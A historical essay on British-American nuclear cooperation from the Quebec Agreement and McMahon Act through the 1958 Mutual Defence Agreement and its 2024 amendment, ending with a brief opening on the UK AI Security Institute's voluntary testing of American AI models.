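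The Quebec Agreement's promise that the United States would ask Britain's consent before using the bomb remained in place, because the Act contained no rule against it. When American legislators found out about the promise in 1947, they disliked it more than any other part of the agreement.

### Who knew, and why they kept quiet

Several senior officials in the administration knew about the Quebec Agreement. Truman had cited it in his telegram to Attlee in April 1946, six weeks before the Senate voted. Byrnes and Bush attended a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in December 1945, according to minutes published by the U.S. Department of State. In May 1946 Acheson advised Truman on what the November memorandum with Britain meant. Groves had used the Quebec terms for years to limit what the British could see.

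Bush, Conant and Groves also testified to Congress on the May–Johnson atomic energy bill in October 1945, and Byrnes and Groves appeared at McMahon's closed session after the spy scandal. Secrecy would explain why they did not discuss the agreement at a public hearing. It is a weaker excuse for the closed session, where Groves was willing to discuss a Soviet spy.

McMahon later said that nobody had told him or his colleagues on the Senate committee the nature of the agreements. The senators almost certainly knew about the partnership itself, since Truman had discussed it with reporters in the autumn of 1945. But they did not have the text, which included the British veto and the clauses on exchanging information. They could not easily have asked for it, because they did not know it existed.

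The officials' reasons for keeping quiet have to be inferred. Telling Congress could have led to a leak during the United Nations talks, where the administration was already worried about how a private deal with Britain would look. Truman was also arguing with Attlee over what the United States owed Britain. If he had shown senators the papers, he would have had to explain why he was resisting the British interpretation, or defend a British veto over American bombs. Groves thought the original bill was too lax and had no interest in giving McMahon a reason to make an exception. Truman still wanted secrecy in 1951, when he asked Churchill not to call publicly for the Quebec Agreement to be released.

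The British did not tell McMahon either. When Churchill attacked the Labour government's handling of the matter in the House of Commons on 5 April 1954, Attlee replied that he had assumed the Americans had informed their own senators: "I did not know. They did not tell me. How could I know?" (Hansard, 1954). Herbert Morrison, who had been his deputy, pointed out that publishing the agreement without the American government's consent would have been a breach of faith.

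Attlee had good reason not to tell the Senate committee about the agreement. Both governments wanted it kept secret, and going behind Truman's back would have put the whole relationship at risk. Still, he knew that the bill was dangerous. The British had warned Truman that it might prohibit sharing with them, and Attlee's appeal for full information after the Senate vote mentioned that the bill had passed, according to the archive summary of *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). He could have asked Truman privately whether McMahon had seen the agreement. Churchill thought the British should have confronted the Americans with the text. Truman and his officials already had it, but Congress needed to see it too.

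### "If we had seen this agreement"

The best-known claim about the Act, that it would never have passed if Congress had known about the wartime promises, comes from Churchill's account of a private conversation. He told the Commons that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). McMahon supposedly replied at once that there would have been no McMahon Act "if we had seen this agreement".

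McMahon had died by the time Churchill repeated this to blame Attlee's government for losing the wartime arrangements. Nally, a Labour MP, asked Churchill whether he thought his summary of the conversation was accurate. Churchill did not answer, and objected that Nally had withdrawn a written question on the subject.

There is better evidence for a weaker version of this claim. Churchill also quoted a public statement in which McMahon said that the agreement "was not disclosed" to his committee because of "a series of unfortunate circumstances", and that Congress might now rethink the whole situation. Churchill connected this statement with Britain's successful test in Australia, but McMahon died in July 1952, before the test, so he must have been looking ahead to it. McMahon was clearly sympathetic to Britain by then, but he did not say in public that his committee would have written a different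 law in 1946.

Taken literally, the private remark is implausible. The United States needed some law to decide who would own the plants and control the bombs, and most of the fight in Congress had been about that. McMahon may have meant only that the law would not have banned exchange with Britain. That is possible, since his original bill was fairly liberal and he might have proposed an exception. But he would have had to persuade his colleagues just after they had learned about Nunn May, and they would also have learned from the Quebec Agreement that Britain had a veto over the use of American weapons. They might have responded by ending the agreement more explicitly.

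An exception would not by itself have restored the exchange, because by April 1946 Truman had refused to help with a British plant. Even if Congress had left the decision to him, Britain would still have had no Hanford data that summer. But Attlee told the Commons in 1954 that he believed the administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out its agreements until the Senate prevented it.

The Act mattered more in the years that followed. Without it, Truman could have changed his mind when he wanted British ore or when relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Several years later, Arneson was still describing the Act as the "inhibiting factor" in the exchange. Congress did not allow even limited sharing of restricted data with other countries until October 1951, when it passed *Public Law 235* (1951), and even then the president had to make a formal determination and inform the Joint Committee.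 Britain probably lost the chance of a more flexible law because of McMahon's ignorance, but that loss was smaller than Churchill claimed.

### Why Congress wanted the restriction

Ignorance of the Quebec Agreement can explain why the Act has no exception for Britain, but not why Congress wanted to restrict exchange with other countries at all.

Much of the Act's wording reflects the hope for United Nations control. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and King publicly offered to share information on the practical industrial uses of atomic energy once there were enforceable safeguards against its use for destruction. The Act's statement of purpose uses almost the same language, and section 10 makes the condition law. Attlee had therefore publicly endorsed the principle that Congress later applied to Britain. He had assumed that the three partners would keep cooperating with each other while they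 waited for safeguards, but section 10 treated Britain like any other nation.

The idea of releasing information in stages came partly from Vannevar Bush. According to OSTI, he had proposed before the November meeting that all countries first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, and exchange practical information only if that went well. In December Byrnes agreed with the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission that would also work in stages, starting with a free exchange of basic science and ending with inspection. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that the plan ran into a "senatorial hornets' nest". By contrast, Congress required safeguards to be in place before any exchange of industrial information began.

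That reaction is also evidence of a desire to keep the American monopoly, as are the bans on exporting fissionable material and helping to produce it abroad, especially since the Act let the Commission keep buying foreign ore. But a senator who believed that secrecy kept the bomb from Stalin would have voted for the same clauses as one who wanted to keep Britain dependent. Roitto's suggestion that Washington used atomic diplomacy against Britain fits the administration's conduct better than Congress's, because the senators did not know what the administration had promised.

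Spy fears have the clearest connection to the final text, because section 10 became stricter after the scandal. But the hope for international control probably did Britain more lasting damage. The scandal would fade, while the section's restriction on industrial exchange would last until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and Britain could not establish those safeguards without the Soviet Union.

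## 1947 to 1952: uranium bargaining and an independent British bomb

On 8 January 1947, five months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, a small committee of British ministers decided to make atomic bombs. The committee accepted a plan from Lord Portal, who ran the British project, and put William Penney in charge of designing the weapon, although he did not learn of this until May. Parliament learned of the decision sixteen months later, when the defence minister gave an oblique answer to a question the government had arranged.

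Much of the programme was already under way. Ministers had approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, and the chiefs of staff had recommended nuclear weapons in July 1946. The air force formally asked for a bomb on 9 August. At the January 1947 meeting, ministers decided to use the plutonium for bombs, which few people close to the project can have doubted they would do.

### Why Britain wanted its own bomb

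In his 1961 memoirs, Attlee explained the decision to build a British bomb by saying that the United States might have withdrawn and become isolationist again. That fear was reasonable in January 1947, when the North Atlantic alliance was still two years away and Washington had abruptly ended Lend-Lease, its wartime aid, when the war finished. But he was writing fourteen years later, and this was the most respectable reason he could give.

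National standing also mattered. In October 1946 ministers were about to reject a gaseous diffusion plant, which would cost at least £30 million, when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. Michael Perrin, an official at the meeting, recalled Bevin complaining about how the American secretary of state had just talked to him. Bevin wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it", whatever it cost. Britain was very short of money. A coal shortage stopped factories early in 1947, and by August the government had spent most of a $3.75 billion American loan. Margaret Gowing concluded that the decision to build a bomb had "emerged" from general assumptions about what a great power must have, rather than in response to an immediate military threat.

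The loss of American information explains less of Britain's decision to build its own bomb. Lord Cherwell had admitted in May 1943 that Britain wanted to make one after the war, and British scientists drew up plans for a national research establishment in November 1944, while most of them were working inside the American project. Being cut off made an American withdrawal easier to imagine. But Britain would almost certainly have gone ahead even with full access, and faster, because the information it kept asking for was how to make plutonium.

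### The ore at Springfields

In July 1946 the Combined Policy Committee agreed that Britain and the United States should divide newly available uranium ore equally. Arneson noted that this arrangement was interim and left both sides free to seek a different division in later years. Each country would pay only for the ore it received, and because this rule was backdated to Japan's surrender, Britain got back some badly needed dollars.

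Britain had almost no use yet for its half of the ore. Its first reactor, a small research pile at Harwell, did not start until August 1947 and held about 33 tons of uranium metal and oxide. The ore piled up at Springfields in Lancashire. By the end of 1946 Britain had received 1,350 tons and was storing another 500 for the Combined Development Trust, because the McMahon Act would have prevented any ore sent to the United States from leaving again. Another 1,400 tons came in 1947. The total of 3,250 tons is close to the figure of about 3,200 that Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, gave Congress (Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

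The American plants used uranium much faster. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976) includes the requirements that the partners agreed in January 1948:

| Purpose | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Running and fuelling reactors | 2,547 tons in 1948 and the same in 1949, including 370 tons each year for a new reactor | 600 tons to fuel two reactors by the end of 1949 |
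| Material passing through the plants | 2,800 tons | 770 tons |
| Reserve | 2,547 tons, falling to 2,176 by the end of 1949 | 660 tons |

Britain therefore held enough uranium to meet American requirements for more than a year, and about 1,200 tons more than its own programme needed before 1950. John Derry of the US Atomic Energy Commission told two senators that without a new arrangement some of the Commission's operations would have had to close. He was defending a deal his agency had helped to negotiate, but the figures suggest a serious shortage.

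### The veto and Marshall aid

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard a summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947 and learned that the United States had promised not to use the bomb without British consent. The objection was partly constitutional, since Congress had never approved the promise or known about it, and partly practical. In a war with the Soviet Union, Britain would be much easier to attack than the United States, so a British government might have good reason to refuse consent just when Washington most wanted to use the bomb.

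Lovett later told the committee that the State Department had "especially wanted to get rid of" such commitments. He said the clause appeared to require consultation with Britain, which understated its terms.

Some members of Congress also saw American aid to Europe as a way to get the ore. In late 1947 Congress was preparing to debate the European Recovery Program, or Marshall Plan, which would fund the rebuilding of western Europe. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record Lovett's warning on 24 November of strong support in Congress for adding uranium clauses to the aid legislation.

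Lovett thought that making uranium a condition of aid would damage relations with Europe and probably produce no uranium. Belgium had dollars and was already selling its ore to the partners. South Africa, a promising future source, had gold and was not part of the aid programme. He argued that no British government could be expected to give up uranium for a sum that would make little difference to its financial crisis. The other American members accepted that aid should not depend on uranium, and the State Department also agreed not to offer information in direct exchange for ore.

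The British heard about the pressure anyway when the talks opened on 10 December. According to the State Department's minutes, Lovett told them that Washington had brought the timetable forward to keep atomic matters out of the congressional debate on aid. The British government was counting on American money and could work out that the aid might be at risk if the talks failed. It is hard to say how much this influenced London, because Lovett's account of the negotiations gives a different reason for the British concession.

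According to Lovett, the British delegates arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. The Americans argued that nobody in the West would be secure if a shortage of uranium held back American bomb production. Halfway through the talks, the British delegates went home to consult ministers and came back ready to release some of the ore. The Canadians sat with the British, but Lovett believed they had also spoken in favour of the American case in London.

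### The modus vivendi

The partners called their arrangement a modus vivendi, a practical way of working together until they could agree on something permanent. On 7 January 1948 Lovett and the British and Canadian ambassadors each stated that their governments intended to proceed on this basis, and the Combined Policy Committee recorded the text in its minutes. State Department lawyers had advised Lovett that an informal, interim arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

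This time the administration told Congress. Lovett showed the draft to Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper the same day, and Vandenberg said he was relieved that the wartime agreements were gone.

The text cancelled all atomic agreements between the partners except those on patents, the ore-buying trust and Brazil, and the public declaration of November 1945. Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb and all the promises of full cooperation that Roosevelt and Truman had signed. The two countries' promise never to use the bomb against each other also lapsed, though nobody seems to have worried about that. Each country had needed the other's consent before sharing atomic secrets with other countries, but now had only to consult it.

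Under the ore terms, the United States would receive all of the Congo's production in 1948 and 1949. The committee would check American stocks every quarter, and if the reserve was below the agreed minimum, it would earmark enough British ore to make up the difference. For example, if the reserve had stood at 2,300 tons at the end of March 1948, the committee would have earmarked 247 tons at Springfields. Each autumn it would review the position and decide whether to ship the earmarked ore or release it. The British stock was to fall over time to about a fifth of its size.

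The information terms were much looser. The partners would cooperate in areas the committee approved, "insofar as this is permitted by the laws of the respective countries". They began with nine areas, including detecting distant nuclear explosions and designing natural-uranium reactors whose heat could be used.

American officials disagreed about how much the law permitted. In November Vannevar Bush had suggested that what the British wanted might count as basic science, which he thought could be exchanged under the McMahon Act. Herbert Marks, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, warned that Congress had written the relevant clause mainly to govern what could be declassified, and had not meant it to authorise secret exchanges with allies. Lovett said the State Department had been willing to ask Congress to change the Act, but would work within it if officials could agree on what it meant.

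The bargain therefore came down to this:

| Subject | What Britain gave the United States | What the United States gave Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb against other countries | Its right to refuse consent to American use | The matching American right over British use, although Britain had no bombs yet |
| Industrial use of atomic energy | Nothing | Release from the president's power to set the terms |
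| Ore | Its share of Congo production for two years, 250 tons already on the way to Britain and a claim on its spare stock | Agreement that Britain should have enough for two reactors and a reserve |
| Information | British results in the nine areas | American results in the nine areas, as far as the Act allowed |

Giving up the ore was a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because Britain could not have used the surplus before 1950. Britain also lost little by giving up the veto, and its industry was now free of the president's control. If Britain made a mistake, it was to accept a fixed schedule for the ore while letting the Americans decide what information to share.

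Lovett told Congress that the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". He had an obvious reason to say this to a suspicious committee, but the first results of the exchange support his claim. In July 1948, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thanked the British for how much they had shown a visiting team of American reactor scientists. Work on detecting distant explosions had not yet begun, and a defence official promised to see to it (State Department, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1948). In the 1950s, Arneson acknowledged that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

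Britain did get at least one piece of information it badly needed. Walter Zinn, an American reactor designer, visited in 1948 and told British engineers how neutron damage makes graphite swell. In 1947, a Hanford engineer could have gone to prison for sharing this kind of information. The British were already machining the graphite blocks for their production reactors and had to change the layout.

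Britain was also deciding how much to share with partners of its own. Scientists from New Zealand, Australia and South Africa had helped with its wartime project, and some were now due to go home. Britain asked the committee to recognise certain fields in which it could cooperate with these countries. According to the State Department's record, it proposed to share information subject to "the principle of current usability", which was very close to the rule James Conant had used against Britain in 1942.

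### The talks of 1949 and Fuchs's confession

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about five years earlier than the British had expected. The agreement on ore was due to expire at the end of the year, which gave the Americans another reason to negotiate.

The Americans offered to make bombs available to Britain if it ended its own weapons programme. The British refused, on the grounds that depending on others for such weapons was not "compatible with our status as a first class power". They proposed instead that the two countries exchange all atomic information. Britain would then stop producing bombs, provided the Americans stored some of theirs in Britain under British control.

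This is the best evidence of what would have stopped the British programme. Having bombs in British hands might have made the programme unnecessary, whereas information alone would probably have sped it up. The proposal would also have given Britain nuclear weapons well before its own target date of late 1952.

Hickenlooper, Vandenberg and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the deal. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and police arrested him on 2 February. Fuchs had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and was working at Harwell, which would have received American secrets under the proposed exchange.

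The deal collapsed. It was already in trouble because its opponents had influence in Congress, which would have had to change the McMahon Act, and Fuchs's confession probably ended its chances. Cutting Britain off could not recover what Fuchs had passed on in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union already had a bomb. But it was reasonable for Americans to hesitate before sending new secrets to a laboratory that had just turned out to employ a spy.

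They did not yet know that Donald Maclean was also a Soviet agent. As a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, he had served on the small committee that drafted the modus vivendi. He fled to Moscow in 1951.

Both governments still needed an orderly way to divide the ore supply after the wider talks failed, and they went on sharing it. Britain had used most of its original allocation by then, and the Americans agreed to let it have another 505 tons from Springfields. It received 561 tons in 1951 and 500 in 1952.

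### Rebuilding the bomb from memory

After the McMahon Act took effect, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days earlier, though they could still remember much of what the papers contained.

Memory of the wartime work was most useful in designing the bomb. Penney's team, first at Fort Halstead in Kent and later at Aldermaston in Berkshire, copied the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki as closely as it could. Several members had worked on implosion at Los Alamos and already understood explosive lenses. The team kept the American choice of slow explosive but used a different fast explosive, RDX, which British armaments researchers had developed.

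They still had to learn how to manufacture the parts. Explosives experts at Woolwich worked out how to machine the lenses and made the first moulds, but the factories did not deliver finished lenses until 1952. Penney had expected to need about 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he realised he needed nearly 500.

The production reactors were a bigger problem because the Americans had kept the British out of Hanford. The British first assumed they would cool their reactors with water, as the Americans did. But water also absorbs neutrons, so if the supply failed, the chain reaction could speed up just as the reactor lost its cooling. The Americans had dealt with this danger by building at a remote site. In Britain, the only suitable sites were in the north and west of Scotland.

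By April 1947 Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the British plants, had persuaded Portal to cool the reactors with gas. Helium looked best, but most of it came from the United States, which would not supply it for weapons production, so the British settled on air. They could now build at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland, where construction started in September 1947. The two reactors began operating in October 1950 and June 1951, but they produced less plutonium than planned because of mistakes in the design calculations.

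The British already had a better process for extracting plutonium than the American one. The chemical method used at Hanford recovered the plutonium but left the uranium in a form that was difficult to reuse. Chemists at the Montreal laboratory had developed a way of recovering both with solvents, which was an advantage for a country short of ore. Although they had tested it on only 20 milligrams of plutonium, Hinton's engineers built a full-sized plant around it. The plant started work in February 1952 and ran for twelve years, exceeding its production targets.

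The first piece of plutonium metal, cast on 31 March 1952, was too impure for a bomb, and scientists at Harwell and Windscale had to improve the process. The first shipment reached Penney in June, and he had enough for a core by his August deadline, partly because his team had found a way to use 15 percent less plutonium. On 3 October Britain exploded the bomb aboard HMS *Plym*, a frigate anchored off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia.

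### What exclusion cost

Britain spent £44 million building its nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953. At the wartime exchange rate, this was less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project had cost. The Americans had paid to explore several methods at once, while the British knew from the start that a plutonium bomb would work.

Exclusion probably accounts for only a small part of the £44 million. In 1945 officials estimated that a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium would cost about £20 million. The £44 million also covered a £5.5 million uranium metal plant and probably most of a £14 million gaseous diffusion plant, which was not ready in time to contribute to the first bomb. That leaves roughly £25 million for Windscale, the weapons laboratory and everything else. Even with a full set of American drawings, Britain would have had to buy the concrete and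 steel and pay the workers. Better information would have avoided some expensive mistakes, such as a faulty uranium gas plant that cost £250,000 to redesign. A plausible guess is that exclusion cost Britain a few million pounds in total.

The delay was more serious. Twenty-one months passed between the approval of a production reactor and the start of construction at Windscale, while the British were still deciding how to cool it, where to put it and even whether to build it. American operating data would have helped them decide sooner, and might have prevented the mistakes that reduced the reactors' output. But shortages of money and skilled workers would have slowed the programme anyway. Full access might have brought the test forward by a year or two, to 1950 or 1951.

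The failure of the 1949 proposal probably caused a longer delay than that. The Royal Air Force received its first British atomic bomb in November 1953, about three years after American bombs under British control could have been available. By then the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the design Britain had copied was eight years old.

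## 1954 to 1958: how Britain regained access

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was on Britain's side. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and told Congress it was out of date. But only Congress could change the law, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw little benefit in sharing secrets with Britain. On 30 August 1954 Eisenhower signed a new Act that allowed some exchange with allies but excluded weapon designs, which Britain did not receive until 1958.

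### What the 1954 Act allowed

Under the McMahon Act, an exception for Britain required a treaty or an agreement that Congress had approved. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* created an easier route, the "agreement for cooperation". The president had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote American defence and security without "unreasonable risk", then send it to the Joint Committee and wait thirty days while Congress was in session. If Congress did nothing in that time, the agreement would go through.

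A civil agreement could cover reactors, ore treatment, health and safety, and even the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. The ally had to guarantee that it would not use any material it received for weapons or other military purposes. A military agreement could cover defence plans, training and the assessment of enemy weapons. An ally could learn a bomb's size, weight, shape and yield, as long as the figures revealed nothing important about its nuclear components. Neither kind of agreement could include data on designing or making a bomb.

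The civil list included much of what Attlee had asked Truman for in 1946. But by 1954 the Windscale reactors had been making plutonium for several years, so the permission came too late to save Britain much work.

The administration had wanted more. In June 1954 Donald Quarles, an assistant defence secretary, asked the Joint Committee to let the president share weapon designs with allies, according to the newspaper report *Designs of A-Weapons* (Papers Past). He argued that the military chiefs could not otherwise do their part in arming the other NATO countries. Congress refused. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) said allies would now receive data for training and for judging an aggressor's capabilities.

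Britain signed a civil agreement and a military one with the United States on 15 June 1955. The military agreement helped with a plan for the Royal Air Force to carry American bombs in wartime, since the British needed to know the bombs' weight and dimensions to adapt their aircraft. The bombs stayed in American custody.

A year later the two governments amended the civil agreement to share submarine propulsion technology. Members of the Joint Committee objected that the 1954 Act might not allow this and that British security might not be good enough. Eisenhower, who was facing an election, withdrew the offer. He revived the exchange in February 1957, and Royal Navy officers began studying the American submarine programme. By October the programme's head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, thought their questions were delaying his work, so he proposed selling Britain a complete reactor instead.

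### What had continued since 1946

Contacts between Britain and the United States support the argument that atomic cooperation never fully stopped between 1946 and 1958. The two governments went on jointly buying and dividing uranium ore, and the modus vivendi of 1948 let them exchange information in nine areas. Britain gave the Americans samples of radioactive debris from its 1956 tests in Australia. When Britain could not supply samples from a later series, American officials proposed exchanging the numerical results of debris analysis, expecting to learn something important about British bomb designs. The United States also helped Britain test hydrogen bombs at Christmas Island, although it claimed the island itself.

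Los Alamos National Laboratory's short history of the relationship therefore exaggerates when it describes the two countries as "unable to share nuclear information" after the 1946 Act. But most of the cooperation that continued was useful to the Americans or required little of them. British and American bomb designers still worked for twelve years without seeing each other's designs, so cooperation had stopped for those at Aldermaston trying to build a hydrogen bomb.

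### Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb

Historians usually credit two events of 1957 with changing this. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and shocked Americans, who had taken their technological lead for granted. Six days later Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their resources. Macmillan went to Washington later that month, and on 25 October Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act.

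Britain did not yet have a hydrogen bomb that worked as intended. In such a bomb, a fission explosion sets off a second stage, in which light nuclei fuse and release much more energy. Britain tested three large bombs in the Pacific on 15 May 1957 (about 300 kilotons, or the force of 300,000 tons of TNT), 31 May (720 kilotons) and 19 June (200 kilotons). The most powerful was really a very large fission bomb, and the other two fell well short of a megaton, or 1,000 kilotons. Britain first passed a megaton on 8 November, when its Grapple X test yielded 1.8 megatons. Another test reached about 3 megatons on 28 April 1958.

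Grapple X came two weeks after Eisenhower's promise, so the test can't have caused the promise. Sputnik explains the timing much better, but it doesn't explain why Britain got so much more than other allies, since Soviet rockets threatened all of them. On 3 December Eisenhower asked congressional leaders for more freedom to cooperate with every NATO country, and Congress narrowed the request.

The British tests mattered more in Congress. Members worried less about British spies once Britain had its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead of the United States. Macmillan believed that a reputation for competence mattered too. One of the Windscale reactors caught fire on the day he wrote to Eisenhower, and he had spare copies of the accident report destroyed so that opponents of cooperation could not use it.

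Neither event explains why Eisenhower was willing to change the law. He had disliked the McMahon Act for years, and in March 1957 he was already asking Macmillan about putting American missiles in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union. Even without Sputnik, he would probably have tried again to change the act. But after the dispute over submarines in 1956, it is hard to believe that Congress would have agreed so quickly.

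### "Substantial progress"

Lewis Strauss, who had opposed the 1949 proposal and now chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent Congress the administration's draft bill in January 1958. His British counterpart, Sir Edwin Plowden, had helped win him over. At the hearings, the administration faced pointed questions about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the House added a condition before passing the bill in June.

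Public Law 85-479, which Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958, let the president transfer certain items or weapon design information to an ally only if that ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

| What the president could approve | For an ally with no bomb of its own | For an ally that had made substantial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Information for defence plans and training | Yes | Yes |
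| A submarine reactor and its fuel | Yes | Yes |
| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | No | Yes |
| Plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons | No | Yes, if it needed them to improve its weapons |
| Weapon design information | No | Yes, if it needed the information to improve its weapons |

An ally without a bomb could also buy other parts of a weapons system, but only if they would not contribute significantly to its ability to make a bomb. Before transferring plutonium to Britain, however, officials had to show that it would help the British make better bombs.

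Only Britain met the 1958 amendment's condition for receiving help, because it had built a bomb without the American help that the McMahon Act denied it. If Britain had accepted the American offer of 1949 and closed its weapons programme in return for American bombs, it would have been armed sooner but might well have failed to meet the condition.

Congress had a sensible reason for the condition, since sharing bomb designs with a country that already makes bombs does not create another nuclear power. But the condition also showed other allies that they had to build a bomb before they could get American help with one, and the members worried about proliferation did not want to encourage that.

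France's experience showed that building a bomb might not be enough either. France tested its first in February 1960. In 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered an agreement with France similar to those with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had a bomb. According to Udell's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), Congress waived the waiting period so that the agreement could take effect at once. But it did not give France the access Britain had.

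The clause did not specify how much progress was substantial, so a government that had conducted only a few tests had a weak claim. Trust also mattered. TIME's *Sighted Sub* reported that the Joint Committee might block even the sale of a nuclear-powered submarine to France. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, opposed giving classified information to countries "whose political structure is unstable and whose security capability is questionable".

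### The Mutual Defence Agreement

Britain and the United States signed their new agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment. Under the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), the two governments would share classified information that they jointly considered necessary for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. They would also exchange other information about atomic weapons when the supplier judged that the recipient needed it to improve its "design, development and fabrication capability".

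Britain could buy one complete submarine propulsion plant, much as Rickover had suggested, and fuel for it for ten years. Neither country could transfer an atomic weapon to the other, and each needed permission to pass on what it received to a third country.

Congress could have blocked the agreement by passing a resolution against it but did not, and the agreement came into force on 4 August. In May 1959 the two governments amended it to let Britain buy weapon components. Macmillan told the Commons that the amendment had to wait before Congress for sixty days (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*).

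| | Quebec Agreement (1943) | Mutual Defence Agreement (1958) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in American law | The president's signature | The president's written approval, under an Act of Congress |
| What Congress knew | Nothing until 1947 | The terms, before they took effect |
| Publication | 1954 | 1958, as a British government paper; Britain registered it with the United Nations in March 1959 |
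| Using the bomb against others | Only with the other government's consent | No provision |
| Ending it | No procedure | By mutual agreement, but either side could end the information article after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, with a year's notice |

This agreement fixed the main legal weakness of the Quebec Agreement because Congress had authorised it in advance. American courts would therefore give it the same rank as a statute, and American officials could share information without risking prison. In 1946 the Americans had used the requirement to register agreements with the United Nations to resist a new one, but registration was no longer a problem.

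The promise was cautious. Each government had to share only what it judged would promote its own defence without "unreasonable risk", and only "in accordance with its applicable laws". If Congress passed another McMahon Act, the United States could stop the exchange and still have a good argument that it had not broken the agreement. Roosevelt had promised Churchill more, but his promises gave American officials no protection from a later statute, whereas officials could carry out the narrower 1958 commitment.

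### The 2024 amendment

In 1959 the governments added an article on transferring materials and equipment. It had an expiry date that they repeatedly extended, in recent years by ten years at a time, and the last extension was due to end on 31 December 2024. On 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment removing the date, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The amendment took effect that November.

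The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the amendment makes the whole agreement "enduring". The amendment also makes the naval propulsion terms reciprocal, so British technology can go to the United States. The two governments will settle any disagreement by talking to each other, without an outside arbiter.

Critics in Parliament objected to ending the agreement's regular renewal. Twenty-seven MPs signed a motion in which they argued that a permanent agreement would violate the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ministry answered that the agreement is consistent with the treaty because it does not cover the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them.

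The House of Lords International Agreements Committee was more concerned about scrutiny. In evidence published as *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid, a defence official, first described many of the changes as housekeeping. He withdrew the word after Lord Boateng asked whether ending a procedure for parliamentary scrutiny was really housekeeping.

The amendment makes Britain's access slightly more secure, because neither government can now end the transfers simply by failing to renew them. But the ministry's memorandum describes no change to the rule that each government decides what it can safely share, and Congress can still change the law.

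### A restored partnership, or dependence?

The first meetings under the agreement, in late August 1958, support the view that it restored the partnership. The Americans disclosed details of nine weapon designs and the British seven. American officials reported that some British advances would be useful to them, and Macmillan wrote in his diary that Britain was in some respects "even further" advanced than the United States. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain gained two years of knowledge. Los Alamos and two other American laboratories still work with Aldermaston, and Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the United States has no comparable agreement with any other country.

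The renewed partnership was in some ways better than the wartime one, because Britain now had its own bombs and its scientists could compare finished designs. But the two countries were no longer running one project, and Britain did not get back its veto over American use of the bomb.

Britain's use of the American designs suggests that it became dependent on the United States. It adapted an American warhead, the W28, to replace the British one in its Yellow Sun bomb. The new version cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the old one. Savings like that gave Britain little reason to keep developing a full range of its own weapons. The navy's first nuclear-powered submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, used an American reactor. From the 1960s Britain bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and later Trident missiles, and fitted them with British warheads. Between 1960 and 1979 it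 also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons.

The agreement did not require any of this. It set no limit on what Britain could design or produce, and British governments repeatedly chose American technology because it was cheaper. Pitt-Rashid accepted that Britain gains more than it gives, and agreed with Lord Boateng's suggestion that on balance the Americans subsidise the British deterrent, calling this "the net effect".

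He also insisted that the prime minister alone controls the deterrent, which is true but answers only part of the criticism. Britain can decide for itself whether to fire a missile, but replacing American missiles and components would take many years and a great deal of money. About 7,000 people work at Aldermaston, so Britain would not be starting from almost nothing, as it was with plutonium reactors in 1945.

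This dependence can matter even when the two governments are on good terms. Britain began testing its weapons underground in Nevada in 1962 and gave up its own test sites. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending American nuclear tests, and British testing stopped too.

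## 2023 to 2026: allied governments and American AI models

Britain has a much smaller role in frontier AI than it had in developing the atomic bomb. American companies build most of the leading models, and a British government agency, AISI, tests some of them before release.

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, after the world's first AI safety summit. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department. Its arrangements with developers are voluntary. No treaty with the United States covers them, and no British statute obliges an American developer to give AISI access.

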